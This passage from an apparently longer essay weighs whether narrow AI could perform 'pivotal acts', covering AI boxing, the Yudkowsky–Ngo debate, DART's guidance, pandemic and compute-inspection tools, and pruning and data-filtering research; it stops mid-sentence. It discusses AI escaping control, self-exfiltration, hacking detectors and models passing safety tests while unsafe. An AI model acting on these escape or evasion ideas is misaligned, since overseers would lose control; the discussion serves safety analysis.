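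*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests keeping a powerful AI in a box and using interactive proofs to solve problems that people can state mathematically. In an interactive proof, a checker asks the AI a series of unpredictable questions about its answer. If each round has at least a one-half chance of exposing a false answer, the chance that a false answer survives k rounds is at most

(1/2)ᵏ

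After 20 rounds, the chance of accepting a false answer is less than one in a million. People could then rely on answers from an AI they didn't trust. They would still need a question whose true answer would help them stop other developers, and the AI would have to stay confined.

The post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* responds more directly to Yudkowsky's challenge. It proposes using a theorem prover to earn $100 billion or more in fields such as finance and materials science. The prover's owners would then fund an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research, and build support for an international ban. The post gives the annual budget of the US National Security Agency as $10 billion, so the money could pay for a large agency for years. The prover might also help the new agency break widely used encryption and discover unknown flaws in software.

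One commenter objected that this was two plans, one to get rich and another to use the wealth to save the world. The prover is mostly useful for earning the money, which a billionaire or a government could supply instead. The agency resembles Turchin's AI Police and would be equally open to abuse. A machine that helps its owners break encryption is not harmless, even if it has no goals of its own.

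### Whether useful ability arrives before dangerous ability

The dispute is about the order in which AI will gain certain abilities. Let H be the most that people can do without AI, U the level of ability an AI needs for a particular pivotal act, and D the level at which an AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe. A pivotal weak act requires

H < U < D

If people can already carry out a pivotal act themselves, they don't need the AI. If the act requires more capability than the level at which AI becomes dangerous, the AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. Yudkowsky claims that every pivotal act falls into one of these two cases, so a single counterexample would refute him. Showing that AI improves gradually would not, because developers could still reach the dangerous level before the useful one.

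A single scale leaves out much of Ngo's case, since an AI can be good at one thing and bad at another. Suppose an AI needs a score of 120 in science to develop some protective technology, and a score of 110 in strategy to seize power. If its strategy score always equals its science score, it becomes dangerous before it is useful. If its strategy score rises only half as fast, it will have reached just 60 when the AI is ready to do the work. (All these numbers are invented.)

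Ngo expected such a lag because AI training can differ from human evolution. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for power, and evolution did very little to prepare their brains for science. Developers can train an AI on science directly, without rewarding it for dominating anyone. The AI might therefore match Einstein at science well before it became equally good at taking over the world.

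Yudkowsky broadly agreed with this, but he thought people would overestimate how far they could push the scientific ability without getting the dangerous one. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, which people do with general abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as making stone tools and dealing with each other. An AI's scientific abilities might carry over to manipulating people in a similar way. Ngo answered that people also have the opposite bias, and tend to treat different abilities as one thing when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed and added that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind that could see could also hear.

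They also agreed, more or less, on which tasks were safer. Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous than proving theorems, partly because people have to understand and judge the results. A scientist must also form hypotheses about the real world, and may have to plan experiments. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider that others had built and run wouldn't have to plan experiments, and Yudkowsky accepted that this might be less dangerous. But he couldn't see how it would lead to a pivotal act.

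Ngo's own candidate was AI safety research. An AI might make a breakthrough before it could seize power, and people could use the result to build safer systems. Yudkowsky considered this job especially dangerous because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would rather use an AI that could design tiny machines, if it could do so with less knowledge of people. Ngo said he wasn't sure which pivotal acts he would defend and needed to think about it more. This is the weakest part of his case, because he gives good reasons to expect some useful abilities early but doesn't show that they would be enough to stop a reckless developer.

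Developers might be able to delay the dangerous abilities. A comment on the forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* proposes withholding enough information about the physical world and human biology that an AI couldn't plan a takeover, and using only solutions that people can verify or test. Yudkowsky also expected any workable solution to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects. However, to perform a pivotal act, the AI might need the information that makes it dangerous.

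Another possible limit was how long an AI could stay on task. Ngo imagined an AI that could do excellent science for a few hours or days but would forget what it was doing if it ran for weeks. This now looks like a poor safeguard. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the research organisation METR found the length of tasks AIs can complete to be growing exponentially, and that companies are building more independent agents because customers want them.

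The mathematical results of 2026 fit Ngo's expectations, but they do little to settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had also said that superhuman skill at theorem proving might be slow to turn into an ability to take over the world. A better test would be whether an AI could make great progress in a field closer to a pivotal act, such as finding hidden computing sites, while remaining poor at deception and strategy.

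Others say that a pivotal weak act may exist even if no one has named one. Anyone with a workable plan to stop every rival laboratory might well keep it secret, as Yudkowsky does with his preferred act. This is a fair objection to his certainty, but secrecy isn't evidence that a plan exists, and people who want the world to rely on a narrow system should be able to explain what it would do.

### Many institutions in place of one act

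Critch agrees that no weak act would be enough, but he doesn't think that one institution or AI has to do everything. He proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of a large change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if, say, companies designed the devices and different countries installed them.

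In an earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that even planning a pivotal act could do harm. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies. Its competitors may hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety, and take more risks to get ahead. If the laboratory does build a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. Critch suggests that laboratories instead show influential outsiders surprising new AI abilities as they develop them, to give them evidence for regulating AI.

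Yudkowsky replied that the immune system was frightening too, and only sounded better because Critch had left it vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Other commenters worried that the system could be hacked. A program that plays noughts and crosses can be almost impossible to hack because it does so little, but one that recognises rogue AIs has to process complicated data from unsafe computers and receive regular updates, so a capable AI might find a way to disable it. This is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's dilemma, since a detector simple enough to be secure might be too simple to recognise rogue AIs. A false alarm could also be disastrous if the system responded by destroying equipment in another country.

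These objections are strong against the pulse devices but weaker against dividing the work. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no advanced technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and more of one reduces the need for the other. For instance, if governments have already agreed to inspect computing sites, an AI may only have to help inspectors read the records.

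The AI could be worth building even though the governments would be doing the work, an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares make to the idea of banning everything except theorem provers and could make here. Suppose the inspections have a 20 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe without the AI and 25 per cent with it. The AI would be far from pivotal, since the inspections would still probably fail, but it would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points.

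Another commenter pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they don't expect institutions like the United Nations to act, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch claims only that a pivotal process is safer and more practical than a pivotal act, not that it will succeed. Someone more pessimistic about governments will want the AI to do more of the work, and will therefore need a more capable and more dangerous one.

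## What specialised systems can do against asteroids, pandemics and dangerous AI

How much an AI has to do depends on the hazard. A small, specialised program has already helped NASA change the path of an asteroid. Specialised tools are also useful against pandemics, though some could help an attacker. The most promising tools against dangerous AI would mainly help people check what other people are doing.

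### Steering a spacecraft into an asteroid

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, was meant to show whether a collision could measurably change an asteroid's path.

People navigated DART for nearly all of its ten-month flight. *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)* (Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California tracked the spacecraft by radio, studied pictures from its camera during the last month, and planned course corrections until 12 hours before impact. The team also had to improve the estimate of Didymos's own orbit, because the estimate before launch was so imprecise that DART would have missed. Each round of calculations on the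 ground took a few hours, and the camera couldn't distinguish Dimorphos until shortly before impact, so software on the spacecraft had to do the final steering.

This software, SMART Nav, took control of DART 4 hours and 5 minutes before impact, according to *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023). Its designers had programmed it to aim for Didymos until it could reliably detect Dimorphos, the smaller, dimmer asteroid beside it. It first detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and began steering towards it 50 minutes before impact. It stopped manoeuvring for the last two and a half minutes to keep the final pictures sharp. DART struck within about 25 metres of Dimorphos's centre, at 6.1 kilometres per second.

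SMART Nav told the two asteroids apart by comparing bright patches in the pictures with where each asteroid should be relative to the other. In the last few minutes, shadows on the asteroid's surface produced extra patches, but by then the program was relying on its own running estimate of Dimorphos's position. Chen, Jensenius and colleagues report in *NASA’s Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav* that the spacecraft manoeuvred for only 28 minutes and 48 seconds in total, all after the program had locked on to Dimorphos.

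The steering used a method called proportional navigation. If an object stays in the same direction while it gets closer, you are going to hit it. If its direction changes, you need to turn, and the faster it changes, the harder you need to turn:

a = N × V × (dλ/dt)

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which the two objects approach each other, λ is the angle of the line between them, and N is a constant the engineers choose. Correcting the aim earlier also takes less sideways speed. The two asteroids are about a kilometre apart, so moving the aim from one to the other 50 minutes before impact takes a sideways speed of about 1,000 m ÷ 3,000 s, or 0.33 metres per second. Making the same correction five minutes before impact would take ten times that speed.

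SMART Nav is guidance software, not a learning system. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *SMART Nav* describes it as a set of algorithms on a processor about as powerful as the first PlayStation. Nobody had seen the shape of Dimorphos beforehand, so the engineers tested the program in many simulated approaches with varied conditions. They also tested parts of it in flight and adjusted its parameters by hand where necessary, as Chen, Jensenius and colleagues (2023) explain in *SMART Nav*. DART is therefore good evidence that a narrow program can do a demanding protective job without supervision for a few hours. It is not evidence about machine learning, and it suggests that this part of asteroid defence may need very little of what people now call AI.

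### How far the asteroid moved

Before the DART spacecraft hit it, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, found that the impact shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. If the asteroid had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. Much of the push came from rock thrown back into space by the impact, which drove the asteroid the other way. Simulations had allowed for this effect, and some had predicted a change of more than 40 minutes, but nobody knew in advance where in that range the result would fall.

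To protect the Earth, a mission has to change an asteroid's path around the Sun. DART did this too, though only slightly. *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports that the speed of the pair along its orbit changed by 11.7 micrometres per second, the first time anyone had measured such a change caused by people. A simplified formula gives a similar figure:

Δv = β × m × v / M

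The spacecraft's mass m was 579 kilograms and its speed v was 6,145 metres per second. The two asteroids together have a mass M of about 5.6 × 10¹¹ kilograms. The factor β, which accounts for the extra push from rock thrown off by the impact, was about 2 for the motion around the Sun. These values give a change in speed of 12.7 micrometres per second, ignoring the direction of the push.

An object moving at 11.7 micrometres per second drifts less than 4 kilometres in ten years. A mission would have to change an asteroid's speed by about 2 centimetres per second to shift it by the Earth's radius in that time, or by about 20 centimetres per second with only one year left. These are straight-line estimates, and the real figures depend on the orbit. Daly and colleagues therefore say that the method requires at least several years of warning, and preferably decades.

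Pictures sent back by the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft in November 2026 showed that DART had left a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos itself, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). The asteroid is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders, some as big as washing machines, are moving around it and its companion, Didymos. SMART Nav had steered DART almost perfectly, but the size of the deflection depended on the strength and structure of a pile of rubble, which a more capable onboard program could not have measured in time. More experiments and closer inspection of asteroids would probably improve planetary defence more than better steering would.

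### Finding asteroids in time

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began full operation in late June 2026. Its telescope photographs the sky repeatedly, and software picks out the faint points that move. The software then has to work out which points on different nights are the same object. If each of three nights had 1,000 unidentified points, there would be a billion ways to choose one from each night. It must find the few combinations that fit a real orbit around the Sun.

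According to the University of Washington (2026), its researchers had to design new asteroid-finding software for the Rubin Observatory because of the observatory's unusual pattern of observations. Before the observatory was ready, they tested one algorithm on other data, and it found its first near-Earth asteroid in 2023. The new software then found more than 11,000 previously unrecorded asteroids in about a month and a half of Rubin's early observations, and the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the international catalogue, confirmed them. Only 33 were near-Earth objects, whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The researchers expect Rubin to find nearly 90,000 more near-Earth objects.

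By early September, the Rubin Observatory's total had reached at least 35,000 asteroids, including 47 near-Earth asteroids, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. There are roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids about 140 metres long, big enough to destroy a large city, and astronomers have found just under half of them. They have found nearly all of those that could end civilisation, and none is on course to hit the Earth, so telescopes and fairly ordinary software had removed most of the existential risk from asteroids before Rubin opened. The remaining work is well worth doing, but it mainly protects cities and regions.

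Comets are harder to defend against than asteroids because one from far beyond the planets might give only a few months' warning. No present search program can identify an object still too distant and faint to see, and a spacecraft like DART would have too little time to move the comet.

### The deflection dilemma

A program that guides a spacecraft into an asteroid works equally well whatever the mission's purpose. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that any technology for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma. They conceded that hitting the Earth would be harder than avoiding it, but not vastly harder.

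Sagan and Ostro put the chance that an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe in the following century at about 1 in 5,000. Building a deflection system early would leave people in more danger if the chance of somebody using it to cause such an impact on purpose was greater than this. They thought the risk of misuse was unknown but probably much higher. They pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had both governed modern industrial states, and that the threat of retaliation would probably not have stopped Hitler. They also worried about religious fanatics and incompetent technicians.

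A more complete asteroid catalogue would also help an attacker. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids roughly a kilometre wide that crossed the Earth's orbit. Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it into the Earth. If astronomers found nearly all of the 2,000 or so they thought existed, an attacker might have to wait only a few years. Asteroid-finding software is relatively harmless, but its output is still dual use, because people can use it for both protection and attack.

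Sagan and Ostro still supported searching for asteroids, but advised against building a system to deflect them until somebody found one that was going to hit Earth. A good survey would probably give decades of warning, so little would be lost by waiting, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer. They did not say the same of comets, and thought an adequate defence against those would be unaffordable and create even worse risks.

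*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, argues that the danger has been overstated. An asteroid would be a very poor weapon for almost any government. It would take months or longer to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and the victims might be able to deflect it. It could kill the attacker's own people, and the attacker could use it only once. Anyone able to redirect a large asteroid could also make simpler weapons of mass destruction, and a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons much cheaper.

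Founders Pledge also argues that it is easier to miss the Earth than to hit it. Suppose an attacker can send an asteroid anywhere within a circle of 100,000 kilometres around the Earth. The Earth, with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, takes up only

(6,371 / 100,000)² ≈ 0.4 per cent

of that circle. A defender can use the other 99.6 per cent. The DART results support this point, because a defender can accept a push that turns out to be several times stronger than expected, whereas an attacker who misjudged it that badly would miss. An attacker could correct the path with a series of small pushes, as Sagan and Ostro suggested for defence, but this would take longer and be easier to notice.

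The argument that the risk is small seems stronger for the near future. Deterrence would not work on everybody, as Sagan and Ostro said, but someone who doesn't care about retaliation has easier weapons to choose from. DART itself was far too weak to be dangerous. Before the impact, *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022) noted that the spacecraft could not put the asteroids on a collision course with the Earth. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may grow if people settle other planets and routinely move asteroids for mining.

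The natural risk has also fallen since 1994, because astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids. Even a very small risk of misuse could therefore be larger than the risk that a deflection system would remove. This is a reason not to keep a fleet of powerful interceptors permanently ready, but it hardly counts against guidance software, since an attacker's main difficulty is finding a suitable asteroid and enough energy to move it. The software would matter more if someone hijacked a real mission. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a longer version of the Founders Pledge article, considers this possibility and concludes that a system built only to push an asteroid away might not be accurate enough to direct one at the Earth. It suggests that philanthropists could press for better computer security if anyone organised a large deflection mission.

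### Detecting and slowing a pandemic

If biological weapons are easier to use than asteroids, an attacker is more likely to start a pandemic than to redirect an asteroid. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest two ways AI could help protect against pandemics. The first is screening the orders that laboratories place with companies that make genetic material. A program can compare each order with what scientists know about dangerous viruses and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. The second is biosurveillance, in which software looks for signs that an unfamiliar infection is spreading.

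Early detection helps because infections can grow exponentially. If the number of infections doubles every T days, it grows in t days by a factor of

2^(t/T)

An outbreak that doubles every four days and is noticed at 8,000 infections had only 1,000 infections 12 days earlier. A health service might be able to trace the contacts of 1,000 people but not of 8,000.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest that AI could improve contact tracing by giving each person advice based on detailed information about their own exposure. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. To make an epidemic shrink, people have to prevent more than

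1 − 1/R

of those infections. If R is 2, they must prevent more than half. Now suppose a tracing tool reaches 80 per cent of the people who would pass on the infection, and 60 per cent of those it reaches stay at home and infect nobody. Together they prevent 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of infections, so the epidemic keeps growing slowly. If the tool reached 90 per cent, or if 70 per cent of people followed its advice, the epidemic would shrink. (The percentages are invented.) A better program can therefore be decisive, but only if people are already willing to do most of what is necessary.

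Models trained on biological data can help vaccine researchers predict the shape of a viral protein and choose promising designs to test. If design takes 20 days and testing and manufacturing take another 300, a model that cuts design to 2 days shortens the whole process by less than 6 per cent. Governments could save more time by preparing trials and factories in advance. Models might also help by raising the chance that the first design works, since a failed trial can delay a vaccine by months.

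Screening depends on nearly every supplier taking part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Even an excellent program doesn't give suppliers a reason to pay for it or turn away business, so governments may have to require its use.

### Biological models that could help an attacker

Some biological models are much more clearly dual use than asteroid software. If a model can predict how changes to a virus would affect people's immunity to it, researchers can use it to prepare vaccines for variants that haven't appeared yet. An attacker could use the same predictions to find changes that help the virus evade immunity. Limiting the model to biology doesn't remove this danger, as Transformer's example of a malicious expert shows.

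To turn a prediction into a weapon, however, an attacker would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and a wrong prediction could waste all of them. Defenders have to act on predictions too, and in some ways their task is harder, because they must show that a vaccine is safe, make enough for a whole population and persuade people to take it. With asteroids, the defender has a simpler task than the attacker and can accept a rough result. It is not at all clear that a biological model used by both sides would favour defence in the same way.

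Developers can reduce the risk of misuse by choosing which tools to build. A program that notices unusual patterns of illness gives an attacker little help in causing one. Screening software is also mainly defensive, though its developers may have to keep parts of its reference data secret. Models that propose new biological designs need more protection. Developers could exclude data on viruses that infect people from the training data, or give access only to researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Both measures can hinder useful research, because vaccine researchers may need the missing data and a scientist in a small laboratory may find it hard to get approval. Controlled access also works only while the developer controls every copy, and developers cannot reliably recall a model once people can download it.

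The order in which tools arrive may matter as much as how good they are. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could help if it brought a protective ability into use before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. A screening system that most suppliers adopt a year before powerful design models become widely available would be much more useful than the same system adopted a year after. They add that people can often speed up a protective tool without anybody's permission, for example by collecting the data it needs or designing tests for it, whereas delaying a dangerous tool may take wide agreement.

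### Tools for checking limits on AI

Most of the tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose against dangerous AI would work indirectly, by helping people agree to develop AI more slowly and verify that everyone is keeping the agreement. Two governments might both prefer to limit AI training but refuse to sign a treaty because each fears the other will cheat. Better monitoring could solve this. An AI could also act as an arms inspector, examining secret information and reporting only whether there had been a violation.

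A limit on computing power is a natural thing to check, because training a large model takes a great many chips. The most that a computing site can do is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of capacity in use × seconds

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity. In 30 days it can carry out about 10²⁵ operations. If a treaty limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations, this site would need nearly ten months to exceed the limit, while a site with ten times as many chips would need about one month. Inspectors who knew the number of chips could work out how often they had to visit. A specialised program could use records of electricity use and network traffic to estimate whether the chips were training one large model or answering customers' requests.

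Such a program wouldn't have to be perfect. If monthly checks each had an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden project, the chance that it would go unnoticed for six months would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. But the checks might not be independent, because a developer who had found a way to disguise training as ordinary work might get past all six. Unlike an asteroid, a developer can study the inspection system and look for gaps. The inspectors would have to keep changing their methods, and they would need a way to find undeclared sites.

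The amount of computing is also only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can get a stronger model from the same number of operations, so a limit that was safe one year could be too high the next. The program can check whether a site has kept to the limit, but it can't determine the right limit or make a government act on a violation. The latter is the difficulty Yudkowsky sees in relying on weak systems.

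Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest two more direct uses. AI could improve information security, making it harder for someone to steal a powerful model or for a model to copy itself out of its developer's computers. It could also automate research on AI safety, including how models work internally and how to control models that people don't trust. They think that with this automation, enough spending on computing could solve a problem that people couldn't solve in time themselves.

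Both uses have risks. A program that finds security flaws can help a company repair them or an intruder exploit them. Safety research is harder to judge than a spacecraft's course. A model might pass every test because it is safe, or because the tests resemble its training and miss the situations where it fails. Automated research that optimised models to pass known tests could make them look much safer than they are. Researchers would need new tests and people who can understand the results. A system that could do all of this work might not be very specialised. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt choose applications for their purpose and don't require the AI behind them to have limited abilities.

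They also warn about the tools for cooperation. A small group could use some of them to gain power over everyone else and keep it. If AI let governments make threats that nobody could withdraw, they might race to threaten each other first. People could also bind themselves permanently to a bad agreement. An inspection program that outputs only "within the limit" or "over the limit" is relatively safe in this respect, but one with the authority to enforce a treaty would give a lot of power to whoever controlled it.

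### What makes a hazard suitable for a specialised system

The three hazards differ in whether they react to defence, whether people can measure success, and whether the protective system has to understand people. The table also separates ordinary epidemics from deliberate attacks, and developers who break a rule from AIs that have already escaped control.

| Hazard | Does it react? | Can people measure success? | Must the system model people? |
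|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | Yes, by tracking its orbit | No |
| Natural pandemic | It evolves but does not plan | Partly: infections also depend on behaviour and chance | For contact tracing, but much less for vaccine design |
| Biological attack | The attackers do | Poorly: a prevented attack may leave no evidence | Often |
| Forbidden AI training | The developers do | At known sites, but not at hidden ones | Somewhat, to anticipate evasion |
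| AI that has escaped control | Yes, perhaps faster than people can | Poorly: copies may remain hidden | Yes, if it deceives or recruits people |

A test proves less about a defence when the threat can react to it. The DART engineers could trust their simulations because the asteroid Dimorphos would behave the same way whether or not they had rehearsed. A system that stopped every attack last year may fail this year because the attackers have studied it. A virus is in between, because it can evolve to escape a vaccine but doesn't look for the weakest point in a hospital's defences.

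Measurement lets people correct mistakes. Astronomers detected the change in Dimorphos's orbit within days, and another spacecraft photographed the result four years later. If the asteroid had been a real threat, decades from impact, and the deflection had been too small, there would have been time to try again. Defenders against an escaped AI might not get a second attempt or know whether the first had worked.

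A system is harder to keep narrow if it has to understand people. An inspection program that predicts how a company might hide its chips needs some knowledge of how people deceive, but it can rely largely on records of electricity use and equipment. A system opposing an escaped AI that might bribe or persuade people would need to know far more about human motives. Specialised systems therefore have their best chance against dangerous AI before anyone trains it, when defenders can still look for large computing sites and the opponents are human.

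## Whether strong ability in one domain can be built without general ability

Engineers could write DART's steering program by hand because they understood the problem well enough to put it into equations. Nobody can write down rules that reliably predict how a protein folds, so a tool for that job has to learn from data. The proposal therefore depends on whether a system that learns can become very strong in one field without becoming capable in many others.

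Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent AI systems in any field are now general ones. The best models for writing software can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. When developers want a system for one field, they usually take a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This may only be a matter of convenience, since one general model can serve many customers. But some narrow skills may also be very hard to learn without broad training.

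### Learning a hard skill through easier ones

Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input begins with control digits, which indicate the skill to use, followed by task digits, which hold the data. In a small version with six task digits, skill A might cover the first three and skill B the last three. If the task digits are 1 0 1 1 0 0, the correct answers are:

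| Control digits | Skill | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1 0 1 | 2 | Even |
| 0 1 | B | 1 0 0 | 1 | Odd |
| 1 1 | A and B combined | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | Odd |

The network is given only inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn which digits matter. The combined skill has a shortcut, because a network that can already compute the answers for A and B can use them to compute the third.

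The real experiment used 64 task digits and four simple skills, each covering four digits, so the composite skill covered 16. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on the four simple skills and the composite one, 27 of 40 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone learned it within two billion examples. Each batch contained 2,000 composite examples in both cases, so the successful networks didn't get more practice per batch at the composite skill.

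The composite skill is hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, compared with only 635,376 ways to choose four. Finding some of the digits doesn't help, because a network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than chance. A network that has already learned the simple skills only has to combine four answers.

Michaud and colleagues think one layer of artificial neurons may work out the simple parities and the next may combine them. Networks with two such layers learned much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks also learned the composite skill from the mixed examples, so some of the benefit of broader training must have another cause.

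They call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is on other tasks. Parity is unusual because a nearly right answer earns no credit, whereas a program that predicts most of a protein's shape correctly can improve from there. They also point out that developers can train self-driving cars without the huge collections of text that language models need.

The experiment's figures are also less discouraging for specialised systems than they first appear, because the networks only needed to learn the easier parity problems that made up the composite one. By analogy, a protein model might have to learn some simpler chemistry first, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would have to learn politics. The result is more worrying for a system meant to outwit a hostile AI, because the simpler skills it would build on, such as predicting what people will do, are useful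 for many other things.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

If broad training is necessary, developers might still be able to train a general model and extract the part they want, as Drexler suggested. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, usually followed by a little more training to repair the damage. Another is distillation, which trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the next word in a program is "return", ordinary training shows the student only that "return" was correct. A teacher might give "return" a probability of 70 per cent and "yield" 20 per cent, so the student also learns that "yield" would have been reasonable.

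To decide what to prune, Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much its removal would change the network's average error on the skill they wanted to keep:

score = |error with the neuron − error without it|

They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. This would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. To test it, they trained networks on two separate families of parity skills and tried to keep the composite skill from one family while removing the other.

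The two skills were often entangled. After Michaud and colleagues had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, brief extra training could often restore some of the unwanted one. The training was too short to teach a composite skill from nothing, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived the pruning. Entanglement varied greatly with a network's random starting settings, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill completely.

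A penalty during further training gave better results. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each neuron does, and the penalty was

λ × (the sum, over all neurons, of √(the sum of that neuron's squared weights))

where λ sets its strength. A neuron with two weights, 3 and 4, would add √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. Michaud and colleagues applied the penalty while training only on the wanted skill, so a neuron that did little for that skill cost more than it contributed and its weights shrank together towards zero. Afterwards they could prune more of the network, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

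They then compared pruning with distillation on more realistic tasks. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a general digit recogniser produced small, accurate networks from fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. The result was similar for language models predicting Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and then repairing it took much less data than distilling a model of the same size and accuracy from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty was less useful for this task because it slightly worsened the model's predictions, and simple pruning followed by repair was more efficient.

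The comparison doesn't count the general training that the pruned model had already received. That omission is reasonable if a suitable general model exists anyway. But it makes the comparison less helpful to people who want specialised systems so that nobody has to build more powerful general ones, because somebody would have to build the general model first.

It's also unclear whether the pruned language models were narrow. After a moderate amount of repair, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts scored as least important for Python. The scores had therefore not identified a separate set of "Python neurons", and pruning may have made the model smaller without making it more specialised. Michaud and colleagues did not measure how well the pruned models performed outside Python. They also used a simple pruning strategy and say that a more sophisticated one might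 separate skills better.

They end by asking what intelligence consists of. If a general model is a large collection of mechanisms for separate tasks, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they need. If its abilities come mostly from a single general method of reasoning, a specialised system may never be as strong. The experiments show that extraction can be difficult, but they don't settle the question, because separate mechanisms can share neurons and skills could therefore be entangled in either case.

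### Leaving a dangerous subject out of training

Developers can also narrow a model by removing a dangerous subject and keeping everything else. The most direct way is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and a second program could then check whether a flagged document was about the unwanted subject. The strictest filter skipped this check and removed every flagged document, about 8.4 per cent of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

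The filtered models did much worse on questions about the unwanted subject but about as well as before on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many for a determined attacker, but think good training material might be hard to get. The data they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

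Filtering did not stop the models from answering questions about dangerous biology when they were given a passage that contained the answer. An agent that can search the web could therefore find some of the information its developers filtered out. This matters less for an asteroid planner with no internet access and no way to read documents.

Removing whole documents from the training data also removes harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents,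 the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

Filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than those tested. The result also shows that developers can sometimes separate closely related subjects, such as medicine and biology, quite well.

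### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the relevant text. Another approach lets the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that its developers can later remove. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to reduce its errors. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks some of these changes depending on the training example, so that examples about one subject change only chosen parts of the network.

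Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and set its weights to zero after training. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring the model's knowledge of biology back to the level of an ordinary model:

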